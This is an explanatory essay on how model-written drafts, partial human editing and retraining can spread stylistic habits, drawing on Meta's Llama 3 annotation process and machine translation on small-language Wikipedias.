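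For languages other than English, Meta also reports its sampling temperature. It tried values between 0.2 and 1 in early rounds and used 0.6 in the last. In the earlier closing-line example, a temperature of 0.6 by itself raises the share of the most common line from 40% to about 45%. Meta chose 0.6 partly because higher temperatures made the model switch languages mid-answer, so a developer may have good reasons to accept some loss of variety.

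### What Meta reports about style and length

In the early rounds, Meta found too many emojis and exclamation marks in its data, and it wrote rules to remove or modify the affected examples. It says the data needed careful cleaning because models had written most of it. It also identified overused phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", and adjusted how many examples contained them. In later rounds, it gave the model standing instructions about tone and format before the model generated candidate responses.

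The emojis are the clearest sign in the Llama 3 record that a model's habits can build up even when humans edit its drafts, but they are weak evidence. Meta doesn't say whether the emojis became more common from round to round, or whether they were in the edited responses at all. Because Meta also cleaned the data itself, nobody can tell whether the editors would eventually have removed the emojis without help.

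Meta publishes average response lengths for the preference data and the SFT data, in tokens:

| Type of data | Responses in preference data | Final responses in SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 271.2 | 317.1 |
| Coding | 462.9 | 374.5 |
| Multilingual | 420.9 | 289.7 |
| Reasoning and tools | 129.9 | 301.9 |
| All data | 284.0 | 310.4 |

The English SFT responses are 17% longer, but the coding and multilingual responses are shorter. Because there is no consistent pattern and Meta assembled the two collections differently, the English difference is weak evidence that the reward model favors long answers. Neither column separates edited responses from unedited ones or one round from another. Meta notes that prompts and responses were longer on average than in the data for Llama 2, and takes this as a sign of more complex tasks. It deliberately made the prompts harder as the model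 improved, so we could learn little about editing even from a steady rise in length over the six rounds.

A smaller part of the project, teaching the model to use tools such as a search engine, comes closer to the loop of drafting, editing and retraining. Annotators compared two messages and edited one if both had major problems. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples so that annotators would have fewer edits to make, which saves work but also means that more of each finished message comes from the model.

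The other is image understanding, where annotators could start from a draft by the current model and edit it. Meta regularly replaced that model with a better one trained on the latest data. Meta reports that this increased the volume and quality of the annotations, but it gives no figures and doesn't mention style. During this stage, it froze the language model and trained only the parts that process images and pass the information on, so the edits would not have changed any verbal habits stored in the language model. When Meta later collected preference data on images, it asked annotators to correct inaccuracies but made editing optional, because editing every response would have reduced the amount of data it could collect.

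Some of Meta's technical choices bear on the training problems described earlier. It excluded the end-of-answer marker from the DPO loss because including it could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. It also added an SFT term to keep the preferred responses from becoming less probable. In its early experiments with code, training the largest model on its own output did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta got better results by running the generated programs and having the model fix the ones that failed. Running a program provides a check from outside the model, but there is no comparable test for stylistic choices such as whether to open an answer with "Great question!"

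Llama 3 dates from 2024, and training on human edits continues in other forms. But neither NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* nor GitHub's Copilot announcement records how a habit changed over successive models. Edits may also be a shrinking share of the training data. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, says synthetic data has largely displaced human data for SFT, while the picture for preference data is mixed. It adds that developers often use a single model to write prompts, generate answers and label preferences. The model's stylistic biases can then enter the training data at several points that no editor sees.

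### Machine translation on small Wikipedias

Meta tried to avoid fine-tuning Llama 3 on machine-translated text so that the model would not learn *translationese*, the stilted style of such text. It made an exception for math problems because their language is simple. But its multilingual data also included parallel texts from Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, and Meta doesn't say whether any of those translations began as machine drafts.

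Many Wikipedia articles begin as machine translations of articles in other languages, which editors correct before publishing. Wikimedia's own translation service, MinT, runs on the open models NLLB and OpusMT and covers more than 200 languages, according to *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026), a post on the Wikimedia movement's blog, Diff. Across the Wikipedias in Indian languages, the number of articles made with the Content Translation tool grew from under 11,000 to 59,641 in three years.

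These articles can then become training data. Alshahrani, Alshahrani and Matthews (2023), in *DEPTH+*, note that language researchers often rely on Wikipedia for text in languages other than English, even though native speakers did not write all of it. If developers train the next translation system on such articles, it will learn partly from its predecessors' drafts. This loop can arise without anyone planning it, and the people who correct the articles may not know that they are editing training data.

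Some human editors revise AI drafts very thoroughly. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA) pays translators by the hour to bring articles into other languages, and has published about 10,000 translations. In late 2025 it compared the AI drafts of 119 articles, in 10 language pairs, with the versions that went online. *Ten thousand translated articles* (Diff, 2026), written by OKA's founder, reports that translators modified 27% of the AI-generated text. The study covered 1,068 hours of work, so even at about nine hours per article, translators left 73% of the AI text unchanged.

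The translators had good reasons to leave much of the AI's wording unchanged. About 74% of their corrections fixed problems that the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. As the drafts improved, translators spent less time rewriting awkward sentences and more time checking claims and citations. This probably makes the articles more accurate, but it also means that translators edit less for style. The figures don't show how much of the 73% they kept was distinctively machine-like, since a careful human translator would have chosen many of the same words.

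Some machine drafts are published without any editing. In MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language, more than two thirds of the longer pages contained some uncorrected machine translation. These rough estimates suggest that the share of drafts left uncorrected can matter more than the quality of the corrections. If half of an edition is raw machine translation, and editors remove every trace of machine style from the other half, the edition as a whole still keeps half of the original difference in style from human writing.

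There are also very few people to make corrections. Diff reports that in May 2026 the Gujarati edition had about 30,800 articles, 84 editors active in the past month and three administrators. A high article count can also be misleading, since a single bot wrote almost all of the Cebuano edition's more than six million articles. A translation system trained on that edition could pick up a rigid style that came from neither a language model nor light editing.

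In March 2026, Wikipedia barred contributors from using large language models to write or rewrite articles, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Contributors may still use them to polish their own writing, as long as they do not insert generated passages, and to help with translation. Most of the wording in a published translation can therefore still be machine-generated.

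Around the same time, editors restricted several contributors who were paid to translate with AI, after finding invented claims in their articles. Holwerda (2026), a former professional translator, quotes 404 Media's report of this in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* and argues that translation demands far more than substituting words. But the restrictions responded to factual errors, and editors have much less reason to intervene when a translation is accurate but flat.

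It is easier to see what a feedback loop could remove from a language in translation than in chat. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) recounts earlier experiments on translating the English word "president" into French. The systems used the masculine *président* disproportionately often compared with the feminine *présidente*, and the feminine plural, *présidentes*, disappeared from their output. The form is rare in the data but correct French. An editor would restore it in a sentence about several women, but only if they read that sentence.

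Some evidence also favours machine drafts. Diff notes that editors on the Indian-language Wikipedias delete articles made with Content Translation less often than articles written from scratch. This may partly reflect the choice of subject, since a translated article has usually already survived in another edition, and it isn't evidence about style. In Diff's *Wikimania 2026* (2026), a report on the movement's annual conference, a Basque contributor credits translation tools with helping minority-language editions grow. He likes being able to translate some parts of an article and write others from scratch. The latter would give a training set some independent human text.

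These reports establish that large amounts of lightly edited and unedited machine text are available to developers. They don't trace that text into a new translation system and back into Wikipedia, so they can't show whether machine style in these editions is growing because of retraining or because more people use the tools.

### Why observation can't isolate editing

Suppose a company releases two models a year apart, and a rare phrase is 10% more common in the second. If editors never touched the phrase, an amplification factor of 1.1 would explain the increase. If they removed it from 20% of the drafts that contained it, the factor must have been 1.38, and if they removed it from half, 2.2. The released models look the same in all three cases, even though editing prevented most of the growth in the last one.

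A company that keeps its drafts can measure the removal rate directly, but the other influences remain combined in a single number and are hard to separate even in principle. When a Llama 3 annotator deletes an emoji, the edited response trains the reward model to score answers without emojis higher, and the reward model then selects such answers from unedited text. The resulting drop in emojis would look like an effect of selection, even though it began with an edit. Under OpenAI's Nerdy reward, the influence ran in the other direction, and an editor who deleted an occasional mention of goblins would not have changed the source of those mentions.

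Public text on the web is also changing. Vanmassenhove cites research showing that machine translations make up a substantial part of the multilingual web, and that words such as "delve" and "crucial" became sharply more common in biomedical abstracts after language models became publicly available. A new model can learn these words in pre-training, even if its developer has never collected an edited draft. Two companies' models may therefore sound alike without sharing annotators or fine-tuning data.

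These changes also shift the human baseline that models are compared with. For example, if a model uses "delve" 10 times in every 10,000 sentences and people go from using it once to using it three times, the ratio of model use to human use falls from 10 to just over three. The model would appear more human even though its writing had not changed.

A developer might find more machine style in a model trained on heavily edited drafts than in one trained on lightly edited drafts. But editors change bad drafts more than good ones, so the heavily edited drafts may have been worse to begin with. People also tend to investigate habits that have become conspicuous. OpenAI looked for mentions of goblins because a researcher had noticed some, whereas a phrase that faded after a few rounds of editing would probably never prompt an investigation.

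Some evidence from deployed systems can avoid part of this confusion. OpenAI tracked its creature words within a training process, with and without the Nerdy instruction, so changes in web text between models can't explain the rise. *The AI Democratization Paradox* (Zhu and Walker, 2026) uses a natural experiment to study the arrival of neural machine translation in more than 100 Wikipedia communities. Such a design relies on differences in timing or access that the communities did not choose. The study concerns whether AI spreads knowledge production more widely or amplifies existing disparities, but the same approach could work for style if a developer introduced human editing for some products before others and left the rest of its training unchanged.

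Comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3 can't isolate the effect of human editing on style. Meta describes Llama 3's annotation process as similar to Llama 2's, with an editing step added, but it also increased the pre-training text from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion. Any difference in style could have come from the editors, the new text or another change.
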